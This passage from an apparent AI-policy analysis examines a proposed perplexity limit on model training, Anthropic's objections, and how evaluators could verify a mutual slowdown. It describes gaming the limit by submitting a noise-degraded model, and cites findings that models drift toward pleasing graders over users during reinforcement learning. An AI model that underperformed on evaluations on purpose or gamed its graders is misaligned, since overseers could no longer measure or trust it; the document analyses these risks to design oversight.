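Suppose a text has only two words and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. The model's perplexity on this text is 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely options. A perfect predictor would score 1, so lower is better.

A limit might forbid developers to train a model below a certain perplexity on an agreed text until they had demonstrated their safeguards. Perplexity usually improves smoothly during training, so a developer can estimate before a large run whether it will breach the limit. Perplexity also reflects progress from better methods, which a limit on computing power would not capture. OpenAI had already published figures for its models in November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and Mowshowitz called the release an excellent sign.

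The figures measured how well OpenAI's models predicted the company's own code. Outsiders cannot use that code to test other models. It is also unclear how a limit on perplexity would correspond to human ability. Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models predicted the next word better than people did, though such models were far worse than people at most other things.

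Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures on the same measure and offered to collaborate, but raised three objections. Kaplan knows the measure well because he co-wrote *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which showed that a model's error in predicting text falls predictably as the model grows.

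His broadest objection is that perplexity leaves out much of what makes models capable. It mainly reflects pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach the model to solve problems, give it tools and let it reason for longer. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ enormously in what they can do, and a developer could make a model much more dangerous without crossing the perplexity limit.

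Kaplan also considers the measure easy to game. Developers normally want to look as capable as possible on a benchmark, but under a limit they would want to look less capable. A developer could, for example, submit a version of its model that mixed each prediction half and half with random noise. This would roughly halve the probability given to the correct words, raising the perplexity from 2 to nearly 4. The model would still rank the words in the same order, and the developer could remove the noise afterwards. An evaluator with access to the original model could catch this, but a rival that saw only the published number could not.

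His third objection, which may be the most serious, is that a limit would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which they could still use to improve models that had reached the limit. Apollo Research and OpenAI found in earlier joint work that models can increasingly favour their graders' preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning progresses. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing this stage of training after the year's incidents. A limit on perplexity alone could therefore encourage training that both companies had slowed for safety reasons.

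Anthropic competes with OpenAI and may have its own reasons to prefer another measure. But the objections don't depend on Kaplan's motives, and his offer to collaborate suggests he would rather improve the proposal than block it.

### What a usable measure would need

A common measure would have to assess a model as its developer uses it, after reinforcement learning and with its tools. It could combine perplexity with tests of hacking, long software projects and AI research. Developers would find it harder to hide progress on all of these than on one.

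An outside evaluator would have to choose the test material, keep it secret and replace it regularly. If perplexity remained part of the measure, the evaluator would also have to convert each result to a common unit, such as error per character, because different models divide text into different pieces. The tests would have to be repeatable too, as Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, stressed when METR's access was announced. To detect a deliberately weakened model, the evaluator would need to compare the model with earlier versions and confirm that the company used the same one internally.

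The companies would then have to agree on a numerical limit and on what happens when one of them reaches it. Even with extensive confidential evidence, METR and Anthropic could not be sure whether Anthropic had crossed a fixed threshold. A treaty between suspicious rivals would need a wider margin, perhaps with extra checks starting well before the limit.

Publishing every score would also show each company how close its rivals were, which can make a race more dangerous in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. An evaluator could reduce this risk by announcing only whether each developer was below the limit.

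### What neither scheme can yet show a rival

Suppose OpenAI were willing to match Anthropic's six-week delay if it knew the delay was real. METR's six staff could probably find out, because they have access to internal systems and could ask the people who schedule training. But METR's reports on Anthropic up to early November covered risk and the speed of research, and appeared before the delay was announced. A review that came out in February would be too late to help OpenAI decide.

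In the reverse case, Anthropic would know even less about OpenAI. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers one reinforcement learning run, and Transluce sees only selected models and tests. Neither evaluator could rule out a large run elsewhere in the company unless OpenAI gave it more access. An evaluator at Anthropic might also miss a project that managers kept off the systems it could see.

Both companies can also end the arrangements. If Anthropic suddenly withdrew METR's access, its rivals would have good reason to suspect that something had changed, but they might not notice slower answers to questions or gradually increasing redactions until METR complained.

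An evaluator could support a mutual slowdown by publishing only a short weekly statement, confirming that a named training run had not begun and that the evaluator had been able to look everywhere it needed to. The statement would reveal few trade secrets beyond the schedule the company had already announced. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have offered its rivals such a statement.
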